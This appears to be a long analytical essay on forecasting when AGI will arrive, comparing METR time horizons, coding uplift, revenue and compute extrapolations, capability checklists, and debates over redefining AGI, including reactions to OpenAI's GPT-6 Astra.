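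His other test was revenue. He gave OpenAI about a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion and said that reaching it wouldn't change his view much, but that $500 billion would. In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. That is many times what OpenAI earned when he spoke, but only about a seventh of the $500 billion that he said would change his view.

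### A checklist for AGI

The ten-part score by Hendrycks and colleagues measures progress on a list of abilities but doesn't forecast a date. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They decide what that includes using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental test scores tend to correlate across people.

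Each of the ten abilities divides into narrower ones. General knowledge, for example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth two points each. Testers can use the tasks they think best for each item, so a system can't complete the whole list by saturating a single benchmark. No ability can earn more than ten points, so a system that proves new theorems scores no higher in mathematics than one that has mastered ordinary calculus. A system that scores 100 in total counts as AGI.

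The total rose from 27% for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 57% for GPT-5, released in August 2025. At that pace, about one point a month, an AI would reach 100% in early 2029. But AGI on this definition requires full marks for every ability, so the date depends on the last ability to reach them. Working memory, which holds information in mind during a task, rose from two points to four in those 29 months. At that rate, it would gain the remaining six by late 2032. Long-term memory storage stayed at zero, so its trend gives no date.

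These separate trends aren't reliable forecasts either, because scores can stay at zero and then rise quickly, as the reasoning score did. But they show that two calculations from the same table can give dates years apart, or even differ on whether the total will ever reach 100%.

The 57% score doesn't mean that 57% of the work is done, because Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, and equally weighted abilities can take different amounts of work. If memory storage takes as much work as the other nine abilities together, a system with full marks for those nine would score 90% with half of the work still to do. But if one new kind of memory fixed storage, retrieval and working memory together, the share of work left would be smaller than the share of points missing. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the score doesn't directly predict automation.

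Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that an AI scoring 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage still gets nine points for speed. He doubts that a system that can't retain anything new between sessions should be called generally intelligent. Current models compensate by rereading long records or looking things up. How well these substitutes work matters for a forecast, because software around a model can sometimes supply an ability the model itself seems to lack, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

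The same model can also score differently depending on how psychologists divide up the mind. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the checklist with a standard version of the theory, which has sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell. If they had kept these and GPT-5 had scored zero on each, its total would have been 36%. The standard version also treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If the checklist had done the same, with nine equal parts, GPT-5 would have scored 61%.

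Even so, a list that comes from outside AI has an advantage in arguments about AGI. Aguilera Briones points out that nobody can drop an ability after seeing how a system performs without openly revising the definition, and that a system can't pass by doing well on a few favourable items. But he also notes that the checklist measures breadth across abilities without requiring a system to use them in unfamiliar conditions.

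### Why the lists come out short

People can list only the missing abilities they can describe. Lifland suspected that he was underestimating "work that is hard to even describe as 'tasks'". For example, an engineer may notice that two colleagues have understood a plan differently and sort it out in a short conversation that nobody records. Benchmarks rarely cover such work, so a forecaster sees neither the missing ability nor any progress toward it.

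Researchers built the theory behind the AGI checklist from differences in people's scores on psychological tests. If every adult passes a test, the scores don't vary, and no statistical analysis can find the ability behind them. The theory is therefore most likely to miss abilities that all healthy people share, which, according to Moravec's paradox, are often the hardest for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues added some very easy questions, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, but they had to think of each one themselves.

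These omissions matter less when people take the tests, because human abilities tend to be correlated. Besiroglu, in the interview with Patel, notes that people who solve competition problems well are often good engineers too, while the best AI system at such problems in early 2025 wasn't the best at helping people write code. An employer who tests a person on ten abilities can assume the applicant has many others, but can't be as sure of this with an AI. Scores on different AI benchmarks are strongly correlated, but this is only limited reassurance, because the correlations give no direct evidence about abilities that have no benchmark.

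Lists can also make the remaining work look too large by counting the same work twice, but forecasters can see this problem and correct for it. Lifland gave parallel projects only 1.4 months because he thought an AI that had passed the earlier milestones would already have most of the necessary skills. He also added 5.5 months for gaps he hadn't thought of, but he couldn't check that estimate in the same way. A list is therefore more likely to leave out too much work than to count too much of it twice.

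## How do forecasts measure the remaining distance on one scale?

A forecaster who distrusts lists can leave the missing abilities unnamed and measure the whole distance on one scale. She needs a quantity that grows as AI improves, its value today, the value it must reach, and its rate of growth. Many forecasters use METR's time horizon. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace,

time left = log2(required horizon / current horizon) × doubling time

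A current horizon of 16 hours and a doubling time of four months are close to recent estimates. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings, or 28 months. If it needs three working years, the horizon has to grow 375-fold, which takes 8.6 doublings, or 34 months, so tripling the requirement adds only six months.

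Now suppose instead that the horizon, which rose from 8 to 16 hours in the last four months, keeps gaining 8 hours every four months. It would then take 83 years to reach one working year and 249 years to reach three, so tripling the requirement triples the wait. The two forecasters differ by decades even though they agree about the latest model, the target and the last four months.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the Human Genome Project to argue for measuring progress in doublings. By his account, about seven years into the fifteen-year project, researchers had read only 1% of the genome, and sceptics expected the rest to take centuries. Kurzweil thought the project was about half done, because the amount read was doubling every year and 1% is about seven doublings short of 100%. The project announced its completion in 2003, two years early.

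Kurzweil's argument depended on knowing where the scale ended. The genome has about three billion letters, and nobody expected that figure to be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Even so, the 2003 sequence left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't read, and researchers didn't publish those until 2022. Nobody knows the equivalent total for an automated coder or for AGI.

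### How long a horizon is long enough?

In April 2025, alongside their list of gaps, Lifland and Jurkovic made a forecast based on time horizons. They disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median estimate was a month and a half. Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought the job would need a horizon of six months on real work, timed with the best engineers under strong incentives. He judged this equivalent to ten years on METR's tasks, timed with METR's own testers.

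They also considered that the doubling time might change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. The table applies these three cases to several requirements, starting from 16 hours with a first doubling of four months. "Kokotajlo" in the table refers to Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures.

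| Required horizon | Months if doublings stay the same | Months if each is 10% shorter | Months if each is 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic, 2025) | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| 1 year (Kokotajlo, from April 2026) | 28 | 21 | 38 |
| 3 years (Kokotajlo, before April 2026) | 34 | 24 | 50 |
| 10 years (Lifland, 2025) | 41 | 26 | 67 |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 69 | 33 | 166 |

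If the first doubling of AI's time horizon takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, even an infinite horizon is only 4 / 0.1 = 40 months away, so the exact horizon required for human-level AI hardly matters. One reason to expect shrinking doublings is that someone who can manage a two-month project needs few new skills for a four-month one. Also, if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon has to become infinite at some point, which steady doubling would never achieve. We can't infer from this when the doublings start to shrink.

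All of these requirements are for 80% success, whereas METR's headline figures are for 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. If the same ratio holds for newer models, a 50% horizon of 16 hours corresponds to four hours at 80%. That adds two doublings, or eight months in the steady case, so a horizon of one working year is 36 months away instead of 28.

According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At the new pace, the lower requirement alone accounts for about six months of that roughly eighteen-month shift.

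A success can make a target look smaller as well as larger. Kokotajlo had reason to lower the requirement if Opus 4.6 did more useful work than he had expected from a model with its horizon. But its measured horizon was also one of the new data points behind the shorter doubling time, so if he lowered the requirement mainly because of the long tasks it could finish, he counted the same evidence twice.

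### How far the measurements can be trusted

METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because too few of its tasks at the time were that long. It therefore could not reliably measure any of the seven doublings from 16 to 2,000 hours. In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

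Doublings may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, while difficulty rose at a nearly constant rate outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fitted a trend while models were progressing from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks would have overestimated how fast they improved afterwards.

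Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks that no measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same increase in capability, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same increase in temperature. A forecast can still work without such a unit if the trend stays regular, because the forecaster only has to predict when the horizon will reach a given length. But without the unit, she can't tell from the scale whether to extend a straight line in hours or in doublings.

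Errors in the horizons themselves shift a forecast less than errors in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer, reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Systematic errors in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months. An error in the doubling time accumulates with every doubling. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over seven doublings, that brings the date forward by nearly eight months, which is more than it moved when Kokotajlo cut his requirement to a third.

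The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on large programming jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas as it is on METR's tasks. That is 4.3 doublings, so the same model looks 17 months more advanced on those jobs than on METR's tasks.

It looks less advanced on real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. So their 50% horizon on this work was between two and three hours, far below 16. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's data that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's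 trend implied.

OpenAI's other figures fit that conclusion less well. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, above the 23% agents had achieved in March on tasks half as long. The length of task that agents could complete at that 23% rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. A rough fit to the logarithm of the odds gives a doubling every three to five months, much like METR's trend. Both findings can be right if agents' success on tasks they sometimes complete is improving faster than their dependability. An automated coder needs to be dependable, so Naam's figure is more relevant. But it covers only four months, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved.

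### From time horizons to coding uplift

By August 2026, AI Futures no longer relied on time horizons alone. Its forecasters couldn't say how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and they disagreed about whether each doubling would take less time than the last. They added two other scales, revenue and coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight. Uplift is how many times faster a company's engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters assume that uplift − 1 grows exponentially.

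Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time of uplift − 1 at five months. The wait is then

log2(19 / 1) × 5 ≈ 21 months

The group's full model puts the requirement at 32 instead of 20, but this adds less than four months. The current value is harder to estimate, because it comes largely from asking engineers how much AI helps them. METR found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 in an experiment, though it thought these were too low because engineers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. The wait is 33 months if the current value is 1.2 and 44 months if it is 1.04. Forecasters have a better idea of the requirement for uplift than for time horizons, but they have to guess the starting point, which they knew roughly for time horizons.

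In November, AI Futures changed its forecast again, this time because of how fast models were improving. METR had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic examining its data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

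Three months earlier, the chance of such an acceleration by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such an AI would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up, so this is a harder target than an automated coder. Several simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They support one another less than they seem to, because they rely heavily on the same recent period at one company, partly as reported by its own employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, responding to the forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance for 2027 somewhat under 50%.

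### Revenue

Revenue is an attractive scale because customers pay for work whether or not it resembles a benchmark. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, uses it to forecast the full automation of remote work. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. Erdil multiplies this by four to cover the whole world, which gives about $30 trillion, then lowers the total to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. He counts remote work as automated when AI revenue reaches that level.

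Erdil uses Nvidia's revenue as the current figure because nearly everyone who builds AI systems buys its chips. If that revenue keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. But from early 2023 until he wrote, it grew linearly, with annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take 1,000 quarters, or 250 years. Erdil considers that far too pessimistic and expects a timeline between the two, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

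Suppose that seven doublings are left and the first takes a year. At a steady rate, all seven take seven years. On Erdil's middle path, each doubling takes 1/0.7 times as long as the last, so all seven take 26 years. If growth is linear, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and all seven take 127 years. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was about 20 years, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

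He expects a slowdown because internet companies had one. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Since then it has doubled at most twice, after inflation. Extending the trend in 2000 would have given a forecast of $20 trillion by about 2005. AI may not follow the same course, and it hasn't stayed on the straight line either. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's revenue had more than doubled in a year.

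*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which is about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, to $100 trillion at the end of 2031. Using Erdil's threshold of $20 trillion would move that date only about a year earlier. As with horizons, whether growth continues matters much more than the exact threshold.

Both versions can mislead because revenue depends on prices. If AI could do all remote work but competition pushed its price down to a tenth of today's wages, the industry might earn $2 trillion at full automation. A forecaster waiting for $20 trillion would announce full automation more than three revenue doublings too late. Revenue could also pass the threshold too early if customers bought a lot of AI for work that nobody did before.

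### Compute

Other forecasters measure the distance in the compute that developers use to train a model. This scale is useful because forecasters can estimate the requirement from the human brain, which already does everything on the list. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* uses an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations per second. A thirty-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so their brain has done the equivalent of about 10^24 operations.

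Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, some twenty times as many as in a lifetime of brain activity. GPT-4 wasn't an AGI, so anyone who thought a lifetime's worth would be enough was wrong. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra gave that possibility little weight. She put most of her probability on the larger amounts of compute needed to train a brain-sized network with the methods of the time, and some on the roughly 10^41 operations performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Her median date was 2050.

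Estimates of the compute needed for human-level AI differ by seventeen orders of magnitude depending on whether they are based on a human lifetime or on evolution, so comparisons with the brain constrain the requirement only loosely. The requirement also falls as methods improve. Cotra therefore counted effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. If companies use four times as much compute each year and better methods make it three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

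*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the record of brain-based forecasts as surprisingly good. Around 2000, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted AGI for the late 2020s. Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. His first forecast was wrong. The dates in the other forecasts haven't arrived yet, so those forecasts look good mainly to people who expect AGI soon.

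In a later model, Davidson estimated how much more effective compute it takes to go from AI that can do 20% of the tasks in the economy to AI that can do all of them, rather than treating AGI as a single threshold. If the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing it takes four years. AI that has automated some research tasks also speeds up the growth of effective compute, so the last part of the gap may take less time than the first. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures forecasters, more recent data on compute and efficiency move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

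Erdil applies the brain estimate to running AI rather than training it. He expects that in twenty years, $10 trillion a year could buy 10^26 operations per second, about ten times the total for all human brains. This supports his date for remote work, but it assumes that AI needs at least as much compute as a person to do the same job. He noted in 2025 that the industry earned about $10,000 a year per top-end chip, roughly what the average person worldwide produces, and that this figure had not grown since ChatGPT. At that rate, earning $20 trillion a year would take two billion such chips, but the world had only a few million.

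### Does the scale reach the target?

All these forecasts assume that a high enough value on the scale means AI has reached the target. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh built a model around this assumption in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank the tasks people do by complexity and let technology automate increasingly complex ones. Machines can eventually do every task if complexity has an upper limit, but if there is always a more complex task, people may always have work left even as machines keep advancing.

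Suppose the share of tasks more complex than c is 1/c, a Pareto distribution of index 1, and every tenfold increase in compute lets AI handle tasks twice as complex. Getting from 20% of tasks to 90% then takes three tenfold increases. Getting from 90% to 99% takes a little over three more, and so does getting from 99% to 99.9%. No amount of compute reaches 100%, so Davidson's gap would be infinite.

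An upper limit is more plausible for AGI than this example suggests, because AGI only has to do what people can do, and people have finite brains and short lives. But the limit could still be far beyond the tasks anyone has measured. To give a date, a forecaster has to assume a limit if her target is every task, but not if it is 99% of tasks.

A slowdown is easier to calculate. The table uses the examples above and halves the rate of growth after one year.

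| Scale and distance | Steady growth | Growth halves after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, 16 to 2,000 hours | 28 months | 44 months |
| Coding uplift, 2 to 20 | 21 months | 30 months |
| Revenue, seven yearly doublings | 7 years | 13 years |
| Effective compute, 10,000-fold | 4 years | 7 years |

A slowdown in the growth of time horizons would push back the longest forecasts most, because less of the distance would have been covered when it began. One reason to expect a slowdown is how companies have used reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, attributes the recent fast growth partly to companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning from a small share of their compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, they can't keep expanding it so much faster than everything else.

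A missing ability would show up differently on each scale. Compute would hardly reveal it, since companies can keep building larger data centres whether or not models can learn on the job. Time horizons might also keep growing, because METR has mostly used tasks that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that for the November update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. If the judgement needed for such work doesn't improve as models' other abilities do, AI could reach a horizon of 2,000 hours on checkable tasks and still be unable to run a research project.

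Revenue should eventually stop growing if AI lacks something that customers need, but it could stop for other reasons too. Uplift would show such a gap most clearly. If engineers must still do a tenth of the work themselves at their old speed, uplift can't go above 10, let alone reach 20, and its growth would slow well before that limit. A forecaster watching only the horizon could miss the gap.

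Another way to allow for missing abilities is to use the scale only as far as it is informative and estimate the rest separately. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt doubts that horizons will mean much beyond one month at 80% success. He estimates that fully automating research engineering would take about two more years from that point, even with AI speeding up the work. If the 80% horizon starts at four hours and doubles every four months, it reaches one working month in about 21 months. Adding his two years gives a total of nearly four years, whereas extending the same trend to a horizon of one working year gives three years.

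## Is it reasonable to redefine AGI after each success?

Forecasters can measure the distance to AGI only if the endpoint stays fixed, and critics say people move it after every success. Chess is the standard example. In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A year later, he and two colleagues wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In 1979, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program able to do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

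In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by three and a half games to two and a half. Simon's forecast had come true thirty years late. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second but could only play chess, so Hofstadter's guess was wrong. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, after Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov. He told a reporter that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said Kasparov might still be thinking deeply, but a machine could play chess without doing so, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

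### The AI effect

Many AI researchers have found it unfair to redefine intelligence after each success. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, observed that once somebody solves a problem, people stop treating the solution as evidence of intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that people dismiss a system as mere computation as soon as they understand it. This tendency is called the "AI effect", and if it were the only reason people changed the definition, no machine could ever qualify as intelligent.

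Hofstadter had a good reason to drop chess as a test of intelligence. Skill at chess is a fair sign of general ability in people, but Deep Blue showed that it isn't in machines. If Deep Blue had also been able to learn law and discuss poetry, "it's only computation" would have been a poor reason to dismiss it. That objection is weaker today than it was in 1997, because a single language model can translate, write programs and solve Olympiad problems.

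In the 1980s, researchers began to call some problems "AI-complete", meaning that only a machine with general intelligence could solve them. The name came from "NP-complete", a class of problems in computer science. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, because mathematicians have proved that each can be translated into the others. Nobody had a way to translate chess into law, or image recognition into housework. Computer vision was usually listed as AI-complete, but researchers were guessing that it required general intelligence.

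### Patel's defence

Patel argued in December 2025 that some redefinition is justified. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. He and others thought that general understanding, few-shot learning and reasoning would be enough for AGI.
2. AI systems now have these abilities.
3. AI still can't completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and the AI companies' revenue is far too low for anyone to think it can.
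4. So AGI requires more than these abilities, and the earlier definition was too narrow.

In his third premise, Patel still wants to know when AI will automate knowledge work. He has only changed his mind about which abilities that takes, although he describes this as shifting the goalposts. That change is an ordinary correction for anyone who defines AGI by the jobs it can do. Someone who had defined AGI as the three abilities themselves should instead say that AGI has arrived and is less useful than expected.

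The second premise is weaker than it looks. Patel himself says that GPT-3 didn't "solve" few-shot learning in 2020 and that plenty of progress remains to be made on it. Perhaps the three abilities would be enough if AI had them fully, in which case the old list was right and he counted its items as done too early. A forecaster should then expect more work on familiar problems rather than a search for new ones.

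In a longer version of the essay, Patel points out another source of error. The best people contribute a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so comparing AI with the median worker overestimates what it can earn. AI could fall short in this way even if it had every ability the best people have, but at a lower level. He adds that AI's impact could be explosive once it matches the best people.

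### The ladder of generality

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a historical reason why people keep misjudging how much work is left. They describe progress in AI methods as a "ladder of generality", on which each rung reduces the work of getting a computer to do a new task. Engineers once had to build a machine for each kind of calculation. With programmable computers, they only had to write a new program. With machine learning, they could collect examples instead, and with a language model, they can often just describe the task.

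After each advance in AI, people tend to think that the next one will be enough to reach AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's pioneers saw two big challenges, hardware and software, so AGI felt close once they had programmable machines. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months. They had little way of knowing that the remaining work would include gathering trillions of words of training text, because nobody had the methods that would need it.

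A single remaining step toward AGI may also turn out to be several. Some researchers now say that the missing ability is learning from few examples. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that language models already do this within a conversation, but only for some tasks, and that there may be no single method that works for all tasks.

Earlier forecasts of human-level AI gave dates that were too early because each success revealed another problem to solve. This pattern doesn't show that the next success will reveal yet another, because a field one step from human-level AI would have the same history. It also doesn't show how long the next step will take.

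### Could anything prove them wrong?

If people add another requirement for AGI after each success, no result could ever show that it has arrived. Patel almost invites this objection when he predicts that in 2030 he will say AI has made a lot of progress but also needs "X, Y, and Z".

His target is observable, though. If AI automates 95% of knowledge-work jobs, he has to admit that AGI is here, whatever he thinks of how it works. His dates also leave time for further requirements he hasn't named, as they should if he already expects them. He predicts that human-level learning on the job will take another five to ten years, and that AGI will arrive within "the next decade or two".

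In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the problem by arguing that no particular threshold of capability matters. People care about AGI because of its expected effects on the world, but have to define it by the properties of a system. When a system has the chosen property but doesn't have the expected effects, people look for a different property. On this account, the definition can keep changing without anyone acting in bad faith.

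The requirements of some definitions change even when nobody rewrites them. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Suppose that AI takes over tasks worth 60 out of every 100 dollars of wages, and competition cuts their price to a tenth. Those tasks are now worth 6 dollars out of 46, or 13% of the total. The AI can do everything it could before, but it no longer does most of the valuable work. AI Snake Oil calls humans "a moving target" because they shift to whatever machines can't yet do. A forecaster can prevent this by fixing the date, for instance by asking about the work that people were paid to do in 2026.

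Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities improve quickly, and say that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't count against their view. So no benchmark result can refute their main thesis, but sudden mass automation would. They have also made narrower predictions. In the guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", they repeat their prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

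### Missing ability or slow adoption?

Patel's third premise treats low revenue as a sign of missing abilities, but companies may be slow to use what AI can already do. Patel calls this explanation "cope". He argues that companies hire skilled immigrants all the time, and that an AI that matched a human worker would be easier to hire than a person. It could read a firm's entire message archive in minutes, and employers would know how good it was in advance, since every copy of a tested model is equally good.

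In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) also describes spending over a hundred hours on AI tools for podcast jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He was keen to adopt AI and had no bureaucracy to stop him. He rated the results five out of ten and still hires people because, unlike the models, they learn his preferences.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread through the economy. Firms have to build products around a new technology, train staff and reorganise, and governments may have to change the law. Even tiny obstacles can slow adoption. AI as Normal Technology notes that hardly anyone was using ChatGPT's "thinking" models nearly a year after their release, although users only had to select one. Usage rose sharply when GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically.

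The comparison with immigrants works less well in regulated jobs. A foreign surgeon usually has to requalify, however skilled she is. Similarly, whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor think society shouldn't, and without that permission, no improvement in the model would let it do the whole job.

Revenue alone can't show how much knowledge work AI is able to do. Patel puts the wages of knowledge workers in the tens of trillions of dollars a year, and says that the AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude lower. The gap was probably nearer three. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualised revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, about a thousandth of $30 trillion. If customers paid a tenth of the human wage for work that AI did, AI was doing about 1%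 of knowledge work. It could have been able to do only that 1%, with all potential customers using it, or 50%, with one in fifty using it. Patel's conclusion follows only in the first case.

A better comparison would use firms that have strong reasons to adopt AI and face no barriers to doing so. If they have automated most of their knowledge work while other firms lag behind, adoption is the bottleneck. If they still need nearly all their staff, AI lacks some ability the work requires. Patel's podcast is one such firm, and its experience points to a missing ability, but it is only one case.

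### Revenue ahead of schedule

Patel expected AI models to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. Revenue has risen much faster than that forecast suggests. One report put OpenAI near $70 billion a year, and Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Their combined total of about $135 billion is more than four times the figure for three companies at the end of 2025.

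These figures are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. They are also run rates, which scale up a recent period to a full year, and the two companies may not count sales in the same way. Even if the true total is a third lower, their combined annual revenue is $90 billion. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, one or two more doublings would be enough, and more than three years remain.

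This counts against Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predict. It also counts against a strong version of the adoption argument, because better models evidently found customers quickly, and laws, training and office routines can't have changed much in nine months. But many of these customers may be programmers, who face few of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, so other professions could still be slow to adopt the models.

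Patel expects AGI to earn trillions of dollars, and revenue would have to double almost four more times to get from $135 billion to $2 trillion. Revenue of $135 billion therefore doesn't show that he was wrong to redefine AGI.

### If the last part arrives suddenly

Repeatedly finding that AI still lacks something can make people complacent. Suppose a job can't be automated until AI has all ten of the abilities it requires. Someone who says "there must be something else" after each success will be right nine times. She will be wrong the tenth time, when it matters most because the job can now be automated, and she couldn't have predicted this from her record.

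In June 2025, Patel wrote that AI's value would jump once it could learn on the job, because every copy could share what the others had learned. But he expected plenty of notice, since companies rush to release new methods and would put out a "broken early version" first. By December, he thought AI would improve at this gradually, as it had with few-shot learning.

His reason for expecting notice is weaker now that companies no longer release everything quickly. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. If companies keep their best models to themselves, a model could gain a missing ability well before outsiders learn of it.

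Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the economy to change slowly even then. They concede they could be wrong about AI that improves itself, and want early-warning systems for it. This is sensible, because slow adoption by ordinary businesses wouldn't slow an AI company that used a new model in its own research.

### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

The argument became concrete when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people might one day decide AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model. Earlier in the year, he had said he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI didn't officially declare that it had built AGI, and that Brockman was making a claim about how history would see the moment.

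Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, went further and wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia sells the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, test or threshold. Huang had said months earlier that AGI already existed, but he was using an undemanding definition that an AI agent could meet by creating a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

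The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected at once, replying to Huang that "declaring victory without a definition simply muddies the waters" (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended work in the real world.

Marcus could point to a test from before Astra. At the end of 2024, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing Pulitzer-worthy books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports Marcus's estimate that Astra might manage one or two. But hardly any human could do eight, so failing the test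 doesn't show that a system falls short of ordinary human ability.

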